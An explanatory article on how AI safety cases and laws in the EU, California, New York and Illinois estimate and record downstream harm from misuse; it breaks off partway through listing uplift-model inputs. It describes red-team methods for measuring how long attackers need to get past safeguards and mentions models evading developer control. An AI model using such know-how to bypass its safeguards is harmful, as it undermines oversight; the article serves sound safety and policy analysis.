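# Estimating and documenting the downstream harm of AI misuse in safety cases

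## What is a safety case for misuse, and where does an estimate of harm enter it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a stated way. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore platforms have written them for decades. Since about 2024, researchers and some developers have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. An AI safety case has to address misuse, among other risks. Misuse is when a person or group deliberately uses a model to cause harm, such as by breaking into a company's network or acquiring a biological weapon. The main concern is downstream harm, which is the deaths, injuries, losses or damage to society that follow from misuse. This is distinct from the harmful text or code a model produces, much of which may lead to no harm.

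Whether a safety case needs an estimate of the size and likelihood of harm from misuse depends on the kind of argument the developer makes. Some arguments can partly do without one.

### Claims, sub-claims and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough". The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. Evidence, such as test results or expert reports, supports the smallest claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds: which model, with which safeguards, available to whom, and for how long. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise. A list of good practices is not enough, because a developer can follow every item and still release something dangerous.

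Harm first comes in with the sample objective, which limits acceptable risk to a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Checking a claim like that requires some idea of how many people a given misuse would kill.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked template on cyberattacks for the lower branches of such an argument. It goes from a vague claim near the top, that the system gives attackers no uplift (no increase in their chance of success, speed or reach), to a testable claim at the bottom, that the system scored no higher than an apprentice-level baseline on a set of security exercises. The two claims are connected by decomposition and substitution. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and the developer must also claim that the parts cover everything. Substitution replaces a claim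 about the world with a claim about a test, and the developer must also claim that the test resembles the world. Substitution is probably the more important step in AI safety cases, since no developer can try out a real attack. The template also has a place for "defeaters", which are stated ways in which a claim could fail despite its evidence.

Safety cases come from industries where accidents kill people. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and regulations in 1992 required them for offshore installations. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules for their products. Buhl and colleagues write that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not encourage companies to examine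 the safety of their systems as a whole.

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so an operator has to describe what a major accident would do as well as how often it might happen. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists some of the resulting limits. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. To compare a plant with these limits, the operator must work out whom a release would reach. Between such limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protection until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

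Researchers disagree about how well safety cases transfer to AI. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have adopted the name without much of the practice. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that its not crashing in tests is only one part of the case. This complaint seems fair, since AI safety cases rely heavily on tests made around the time of release. Misuse adds a further difficulty because safety cases were developed to deal with accidents, while security remained a separate field. An engineer can record how often a valve fails, but past frequencies are a poorer guide to attackers, who look for the weakest point and return after it has been repaired. Buhl and colleagues also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in the industries where they originated, although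 practitioners mostly consider them effective.

### Unable to cause harm, or prevented from causing it

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that an AI system is safe into four families. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system behaves well although it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. Safety cases for misuse rely mostly on the first two arguments, inability and control.

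An inability argument starts with a red team, a group whose job is to attack the system, listing the strategies that users could pursue if the model had no restrictions. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies. Finally, the developer shows that the model fails the tasks, even after extra training aimed at them. To save effort, Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the scenarios that demand the least skill, since a model that doesn't help there is unlikely to be a concern in harder ones. The argument's weakness is that outside users may find a strategy or a software add-on that the red team missed, so the developer must also argue that the team is about as inventive as the people it stands in for.

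Goemans and colleagues deliberately left any number of deaths or dollars out of that chain. They set a qualitative objective ("no unacceptable cyber risk") because they think that nobody can yet reliably evaluate quantitative thresholds for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to a figure would suggest a rigour that does not exist.

A safeguard argument starts from a model that *can* help. The developer claims that refusals, classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring and account bans keep the risk low anyway. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work this through for a hypothetical AI assistant. Tests have already shown that the unprotected model gives meaningful help along some harm pathway, the chain of steps from a person's access to the model to harm in the world. An inability case is therefore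 no longer open to the developer. The top claim becomes that, with safeguards, the expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold T, which could be a number of deaths or an amount of money per year. Three claims hold it up:

- The assistant adds to this class of risk only by helping novices along one named pathway.
- While the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk along that pathway stays below T.
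- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is deployed.

The claim about novices is a small inability argument, since it rules out help to experts and help along any other route. If it fails, the calculation covers only part of the harm. The claim about staying below T rests on further claims that the red team is at least as able as real novices, that its requests resemble theirs, and that the developer can correct a worsening situation within a set time (one month in the example, a figure the paper calls arbitrary). An "uplift model" then converts the effort of evading safeguards into a change in risk. This conversion is hard because red-team results are in hours of work and the threshold is in deaths or dollars. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same two kinds of misuse case at Google DeepMind.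 It says that red teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that several developers' evaluations no longer rule out "high" biological misuse risk. For those models, developers are losing the argument that does not require an estimate of harm.

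### The risk equation

Risk from misuse has three factors. In the notation of Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the expected harm along one pathway in a year is

*E = N × P × h*

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm when one does. An analyst computes this for each pathway, with AI and without it, and adds up the differences. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits *N* once more, into the number of attackers and how often each one attacks, which is useful because a model might draw in new attackers or merely speed up the old ones.

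An attack often needs several steps, all of which must succeed. *P* is then the product of the step probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. An attack with three steps at 50, 20 and 20 percent succeeds 2 percent of the time. If a model raises one of the 20 percent steps to 30 percent, *P* rises to 3 percent. Raising the probability of one step raises *P* by the same proportion, so help with a step that attackers already manage nearly every time adds almost nothing.

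The equation also explains why an inability argument can partly avoid an estimate of harm. If the developer shows that the model changes none of the three factors, the harm with the model equals the harm without it, and the difference is zero whether *h* is ten deaths or ten million. Under a safeguard argument, the difference is small but above zero because some attackers will get through, and the developer needs an estimate of *h* to judge whether it matters. An extra one-in-a-million chance is trivial if the result is a stolen password but serious if the result is a pandemic.

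Tests can show only that uplift is too small to detect or below a line the developer has drawn, and the developer needs some view of the consequences to justify that line. Buhl and colleagues say that in a proper safety case, the developer must justify the capability limits and explain why a system below them is safe enough. Developers therefore still make a judgement about harm when they choose what to test and how much help to tolerate, usually without putting a number on the harm.

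### Expected harm and exceedance probability

A hypothetical example shows what the equation captures and what it obscures. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 2 to 3 percent for two kinds of cyberattack, small thefts and a major outage.

| | Small thefts | Major outage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 0.1 (one every ten years) |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $10 billion |
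| Expected loss per year, without the model (2% succeed) | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss per year, with the model (3% succeed) | $30 million | $30 million |
| Chance of losing over $1 billion in a year, without the model | practically zero | about 0.2% |
| Chance of losing over $1 billion in a year, with the model | practically zero | about 0.3% |

Expected harm is the average harm per year, found by weighting each outcome by its probability. The thefts and the outage have the same expected harm as each other, both without the model and with it. Exceedance probability is the chance that harm in a given period is greater than a stated amount, here a billion dollars in a year. The thefts and the outage differ greatly on this measure. The thefts cost about the same every year, and more than a thousand would have to succeed in one year to pass a billion dollars. The outage costs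 nothing in almost every year, but about once in 500 years without the model, or once in 330 with it, it costs ten billion dollars.

A society might reasonably care more about the outage than the average implies. Insurers can absorb a steady $30 million a year, but a single $10 billion loss may bankrupt firms and cut off people who depend on them. Clymer and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators tolerate only lower probabilities for worse outcomes, citing the risk matrix of international civil aviation as an example. Koessler and colleagues find that thresholds made of several pairs of likelihood and severity seem much more common than a single expected value.

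Exceedance probability also leaves out information about severity. It treats a loss of $1.1 billion the same as one of $100 billion, and it ignores everything below the threshold, where most of the thefts' damage lies. The same model can pass under one measure and fail under the other. The sample objective of Buhl and colleagues, the one-in-ten-million chance of 1,000 deaths, is an exceedance limit, while the 2025 safeguards example sets T as an expected value. There is also no agreement on how strict an exceedance limit should be. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a US think tank's comparison of government guidance with company policy, found that the literature puts the maximum tolerable frequency of events with 1,000 or more deaths anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in ten billion per year, a millionfold range.

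### Baseline, marginal and absolute risk

The example took for granted what the world would look like "without the model". The risk in that world is called the baseline risk. Other developers also sell models, which complicates the choice of baseline. GovAI's brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists four candidates: what humans can do in the same tasks, the state of the world at some earlier date, the developer's previous model, and a competitor's model.

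Suppose five developers offer equally capable models with equally good safeguards, and an attacker who loses access to one model switches to another. Together the five models raise the success rate of the major outage from 2 to 3 percent, which adds $10 million a year in expected loss. If any one model were withdrawn, the success rate would stay at 3 percent. Marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what already exists, is therefore about zero for each model. Each developer can truthfully report this, even though the five models together still add $10 million a year in expected loss.

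Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses this by assessing both marginal risk and what it calls "absolute" risk, the industry-wide risk if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. In the invented example, the absolute risk would be the full $10 million. (Other writers use "absolute risk" for the total risk from a single model.) Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company no longer promises to hold absolute risk down by itself because the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections. That may be sound strategy, but marginal risk still does not measure how much harm to expect, and a baseline made of competitors' models rises whenever competitors release something more dangerous. Fixing the baseline at a date avoids this drift. The policy does this in one place, its threshold for novel chemical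 and biological weapons, which compares a team using the model with a team that has only the best models of 2023.

A smaller problem is that stating the increase as a ratio hides its size. A 50% increase is $10 million on a baseline of $20 million, but $10 billion on a baseline of $20 billion. IAPS argues for limiting the amount of risk added above the baseline instead of the ratio to it.

### Why a capability threshold does not measure harm

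Most developers set capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger safeguards, rather than limits in deaths or dollars. The first threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns systems that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. This describes an ability and gives a rough idea of *h*, but it gives no value for *N*, for *P* or for how much the ability would change either. OpenAI's framework does quantify severe harm, as thousands of people dead or injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no probabilities attached to the framework's specific risks and scored it zero on that criterion.

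Anterola and colleagues compare two similar-sounding cyber thresholds, one from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model can do certain things, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's applies when the model gives enough help for "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same model can meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for instance if few attackers would bother to use the ability or if the targets recover quickly.

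There are still decent reasons for using capabilities. A developer can test an ability before release, whereas estimates of risk remain unreliable, and a company that must stay under a risk limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues, who raise both objections, recommend defining how much risk would be too much, using that limit to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and then relying mainly on the capabilities when deciding about a release. The capability threshold then stands in for the harm estimate, so its reliability depends on the reasoning that connects the two.

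### The model alone and the model in its setting

A capability test examines only the model, but the harm also depends on where the model is used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call work on the model alone "upstream" and work on a system in its place of use "downstream". Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. Traditional safety engineering requires this kind of detail about who could be hurt in each setting and how, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) calls for it even when the system is a general-purpose model.

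For misuse, the setting includes who can reach the model, who wants to do harm, and who can stop them. In the major outage example, if the company under attack keeps good backups and the loss falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, the expected harm falls by 90% even though the model is unchanged. A developer can learn something about *P* from laboratory tests, but very little about *h*, which depends on hospitals, banks, power grids and the people who rely on them.

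The estimate of harm also depends on how the model is released. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model open to the public through the developer's own servers. The factor is below 1 if only approved users have access. It can be above 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then copy, retrain and strip of safeguards. These values are their own assumptions, and they say their evidence is weakest here. The direction of each adjustment is easier to defend than its size. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively withdraw a model whose weights are public, so a safety case for one needs more foresight about how the threat will change.

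## What harm does the law require developers to assess and record?

The European Union and three US states legally require developers of the most capable models to assess severe harm and record the results. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but the EU sets no limit on either. California, New York and Illinois set thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, but don't require developers to estimate the probability of reaching those thresholds.

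### How the EU defines systemic risk

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it meets three conditions. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And the impact can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the companies and products that build on it. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

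This definition sets no threshold in deaths or euros. It can include harm that is not measurable in either, such as damage to democratic processes, and harm that doesn't come from a single event. However, its first condition requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the duties may not apply if attackers could do the same thing with a much weaker model.

The Act leaves most of the method to a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Arab 48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories, and adds that an open licence does not exempt a model with systemic risk. Adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act, according to Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose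 AI Models*. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

A signatory starts by identifying risks. It draws up its own list from the kinds of harm in the Act's definition, using what it knows about past incidents and similar models. It must also assess four risks whatever its own list contains:

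- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

All of these risks except loss of control are mainly risks of misuse. For weapons and cyberattacks, the Code describes two ways a model can increase the risk. It can significantly lower the barriers for attackers, which raises the number of attempts *N* or their chance of success *P* in the risk equation, or it can significantly increase the impact of an attack, which raises *h*. The signatory then writes scenarios for each risk.

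In the next step, analysis, the company gathers information that does not depend on its model, such as records of past incidents, and may convene panels of experts. It also tests the model. It then models the risk by setting out the pathways through which the model could lead to harm, and finally estimates the probability and severity of that harm.

Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring developers to estimate downstream harm, but it allows the estimate to be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute gives three examples of acceptable formats: a single score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of words such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact, and a pair of ranges, one in percent and one in euros of damage.

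The format affects what a reader can learn. In the earlier example of a major outage, a model raised the chance of a $10 billion loss from about 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year. An entry of "unlikely" and "high" would not show this change, because it fits the risk both with and without the model. A range of 0.1 to 1 percent would not show it either, but a range is easier to show to be wrong. If such outages began to happen every other year, they would contradict the company's upper estimate of 1 percent, whereas the company could defend "unlikely" for quite a long time.

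Two other provisions encourage numerical estimates. Signatories must use modelling and estimation methods that are at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most companies already do. On request, they must also justify their choice of method to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. One-word scores, such as "moderate" for biological risk, should become harder to defend as quantitative methods improve, but the Code currently offers them as a format.

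### Acceptance criteria and forecasts

Companies decide whether to release a model using acceptance criteria that they write themselves. For each of the four listed risks, a signatory to the Code must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add estimates of risk. The company must consider its estimates of probability and severity when it applies the tiers, but a high estimate does not by itself block a release.

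The company must still explain why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable. That explanation should include the reasoning from capability to harm, which developers often leave unstated. The company must also allow a safety margin for possible errors, such as tests that failed to reveal the model's full ability or safeguards that attackers later bypass. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has added protection and repeated the assessment. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "acceptable" risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same risk and both comply.

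Signatories must also estimate, for each risk that has tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. For example, a company whose best model is in the second of four cyber tiers must estimate when it will have a model in the third. It can give a range (say, four to ten months) or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. It may draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers.

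The company puts the forecasts in its Framework, the document that describes its general method, along with the safeguards it would need at each tier. The AI Office receives the unredacted Framework within five business days of the company's final approval, so it can ask whether the safeguards are likely to be ready in time. The forecasts concern capabilities, and the Code does not require a company to predict how many attacks or how much damage would follow the arrival of the more capable model.

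### The Model Report

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Model Report. Of all the documents that these laws call for, this one is the most like a safety case. The parts that bear most directly on downstream harm are:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
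- the results of the risk modelling and the estimates of probability and severity
- a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities
- the uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model

The second item serves much the same purpose as the "defeaters" in the safety case template of Goemans and colleagues. The fourth concerns how much of the risk the safeguards remove, which is hard to estimate. The report must also contain all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, and any available reports by outside evaluators.

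The company gives the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, and can redact it only on the basis of national security law. It can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and has received an interim version containing the justification. The company generally updates the report for its most capable models every six months, or sooner if something such as a serious incident undermines the justification.

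The public sees at most a summary of the report, which companies publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Code also doesn't require the AI Office to approve a release, so customers may start using a model before officials have finished reading the report.

Signatories must also record harm that has already happened. After a serious incident, they report the resulting harm, who suffered it and the chain of events that led to it. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for even a single death. Companies must then use this information in later estimates. Since laboratory tests reveal very little about *h*, a few years of these reports could help estimators more than another round of testing, provided that companies find out about the incidents.

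### Three states with one definition

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as following the same template. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They place the heaviest duties on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

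The three acts define "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's activities with its model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

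| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 people | More than 50 people | More than 50 people | No figure |
| Property damage or loss | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | No figure |
| Single incident required | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probability | "Foreseeable and material" | "Foreseeable and material" | "Foreseeable and material" | Estimate required, in words or numbers |
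| Authority that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | AI Office |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Maximum fine for the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |

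California came first. Under SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, a large developer writes three kinds of document. The first is a framework, published on its website, that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The second is a transparency report, published no later than the release of each new model, that summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The third is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer sends this summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, and the public has no right to see it.

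New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment was meant to bring the act closer to California's law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act requires the same three documents as California's law, with small differences. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the framework must describe the company's methods "in detail", and companies must submit the confidential summaries every three months unless the state office that receives them agrees to another schedule. The office can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for estimates of probability and severity without a new law, although it doesn't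 have to.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the published documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Because the act does not require an estimate of harm, a clean audit would not mean that anyone had checked one. Most of the act applies from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Transparency reports start that year, but they summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. This gap may not matter much in practice, since California already requires large developers to have a framework.

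In all three states, a developer can redact trade secrets and security information from what it publishes, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but statements made reasonably and in good faith are protected. Even so, a company's lawyers may prefer "we judge the risk to be low" to "we estimate a 0.3 percent chance per year", because an attorney general can much more easily check the second statement against the company's internal documents.

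### What the state definition leaves out

Much of the harm from misuse falls outside the definition. The clause on weapons covers expert-level help that a model gives to a human, but the clause on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step and causes a $5 billion outage, the event probably does not count, even though the gang has clearly misused the model.

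The words "single incident" also exclude harm spread across many smaller events. If 2,000 thefts in a year took $1 million each, the total would be twice the dollar threshold, but no single theft would come near it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have handled this better. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes it as covering harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", though with a higher threshold of 100 people. None of the acts defines "single incident", so a prosecutor might still argue that one coordinated campaign counts as one.

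The acts also only partly define which losses count as damage. A fall in a company's share value does not count. Property includes intangible property, so stolen data could count if someone can put a value on it. The acts do not specify whether revenue that a hospital or factory loses during an outage is "loss of property", and in many cyberattacks that would be a large part of the cost. An estimator would have to settle this before judging whether a scenario reaches $1 billion.

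The definition also contains a baseline. It excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose AI model). Developers can therefore exclude risk from information found in a public textbook, but not from information available only through a competitor's chatbot, which avoids one weakness of marginal risk. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not cover the further help a model gives by correcting a novice's mistakes.

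The same figures also affect which incidents a developer must report. Reportable incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk" and deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control. If someone with an ordinary account used a model to help plan an attack that killed 30 people, the developer would probably not have to report it in any of the three states, but would have to report it within ten days under the EU Code. The state acts don't require developers to state the amount of harm in the report. On California's form, they give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short, plain description. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in the other two states, but 24 hours in all three if lives are in imminent danger.

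### Voluntary guidance in the United States and Britain

The US and UK governments have relied mainly on voluntary texts to address misuse risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024 and January 2025. The drafts advise developers to describe who might misuse a model and how, and to assess the impact of each case. This involves considering the scale of harm, but the drafts do not specify a unit for it.

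The British and South Korean governments sought voluntary promises from companies through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. Companies that joined agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. In principle, the commitments require more than the state laws do, because a company has to state which risks it would not accept. But the company can base its thresholds on capabilities alone, and no regulator enforces the commitments.

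### Does the statutory figure set an acceptable level of risk?

The threshold of "more than 50 people or more than $1 billion" covers the size of an incident but not its probability, so it isn't enough to determine whether a model is too dangerous to release. Suppose one model has a one-in-ten chance each year of contributing to an incident that kills 60 people, and another has a one-in-ten-million chance. The incident passes the threshold in both cases, but most people would want to stop the first model and would hardly think about the second.

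The words "foreseeable and material" in the acts do hint at probability. A court might well decide that a risk of one in ten million is not material, though no act defines the word. Even a material risk does not prevent a release. The developer must assess the risk, summarise its findings and follow its own framework. If it does so honestly, these three acts do not prevent it from releasing the first model too. Akerman, another law firm, compares the Illinois act to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves the judgement to the buyer.

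Like any exceedance measure, the legal threshold does not distinguish between harms above it, so developers file the same paperwork whether a model might contribute to 60 deaths or to a million. The California and New York legislatures say in their preambles that they hope developers will take care in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks, but they did not require developers to estimate that scale.

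To become a limit, the figure would need to be paired with a maximum probability, for instance a rule that the chance of more than 50 casualties must stay below one in 10,000 per year. The sample objective of Buhl and colleagues has this form. A developer could give such a limit some legal force by writing it into its own framework, since a large developer that fails to follow its framework breaks the law in all three states. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is easier to prove that a company broke a precise promise.

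The legislatures' decision not to set a maximum probability is defensible, because estimates of these probabilities are still unreliable and a state would currently have little means of checking whether developers met a limit. The harm figure still helps developers identify which scenarios to look for and makes their published summaries somewhat easier to compare. It is best read as defining which events count, leaving each company to decide how much risk is acceptable. The EU Code also leaves that decision to the company, but requires it to state its criteria, justify them and hold the model back if the risk does not meet them. The Code's approach is more useful for a safety case because a reviewer can at least examine the criteria and challenge them.

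### Enforcement up to December 2026

SB 53 was the only one of the three state acts in force during 2026. Under each act, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum penalty for a first violation of the main duties is $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that makes an incident catastrophic. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, publicity may be a stronger deterrent than the penalty.

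The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have a transition period, so the duties that currently apply to a model depend on its release date as well as its developer.

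The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, some of the most advanced developers received requests about safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, while more than 30 companies received requests about copyright and training data. Arab 48 instead connects the 30 companies with safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more accurate, in which case far fewer than 30 companies were asked about severe harm.

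The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, had named OpenAI and Anthropic and had mentioned several Chinese firms. She also proposed her own rule, that a company should not market a system it calls very dangerous. If regulators applied this rule literally, it would punish the companies that are most candid about risk and give developers a reason to underestimate it.

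The AI Office can request information without finding that a company has broken the law, and it can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. By early December, it appears to have publicly gone no further than these requests under the systemic-risk rules. Public accounts don't make clear whether it asked for estimates of probability and severity.

On 2 December, the EU began applying a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaches of the systemic-risk duties. The legislators decided what harm is acceptable, so a company cannot defend such a system by estimating how many people it would hurt.

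## How can tests of safeguards be turned into an estimate of expected harm?

The example safety case that Clymer and colleagues published in 2025 contains a method for converting a laboratory test into a number of deaths. The EU Code and the state acts do not. The safety case's top claim is that expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold T. To support this claim, the developer measures how much the safeguards delay an attacker and enters the result into an "uplift model", along with estimates of how many people attempt an attack, how long they persist and how much damage a successful attack does.

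The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this as one possible method and not the only one. (The institute is a British government body and helped to write the safety case.)

The developer also has to choose T. Clymer and colleagues suggest converting the risk levels in the developer's own safety framework, such as "high", into quantities. They don't recommend a figure, and the laws don't set one. A developer whose model fails could therefore make it pass by raising T, unless the developer has committed to a figure in advance.

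### Measuring the time that safeguards cost

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. A red team then tries to get useful answers to these requests from the assistant with its safeguards on, while the developer records how long it takes. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant's answer would be without safeguards). This gives a curve for each red team member, relating hours spent to requests answered. The developer combines and extrapolates these curves to get a single trend.

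The developer measures some safeguards, such as account bans, separately. Real bans during the main test would make the team's members spend much of their time getting new accounts. Instead, the developer tells a member when a ban would have occurred and adds a time penalty to their total. A second team measures beforehand how large the penalty should be.

If the red team is slower than real attackers, the safeguards look better than they are. The safety case therefore includes the claim that the team's members are more competent on average than the attackers they represent, "novices" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer pays contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguards and ensures that they own no shares in the company, since shareholders would gain from a release. These precautions seem sensible, but they only make the measurement of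 how long the red team takes more trustworthy.

### From time to expected deaths

The uplift model has six main inputs:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year (an attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm)
- *D*, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- *f(t)*, the distribution of the time *t* that attackers invest in an attempt
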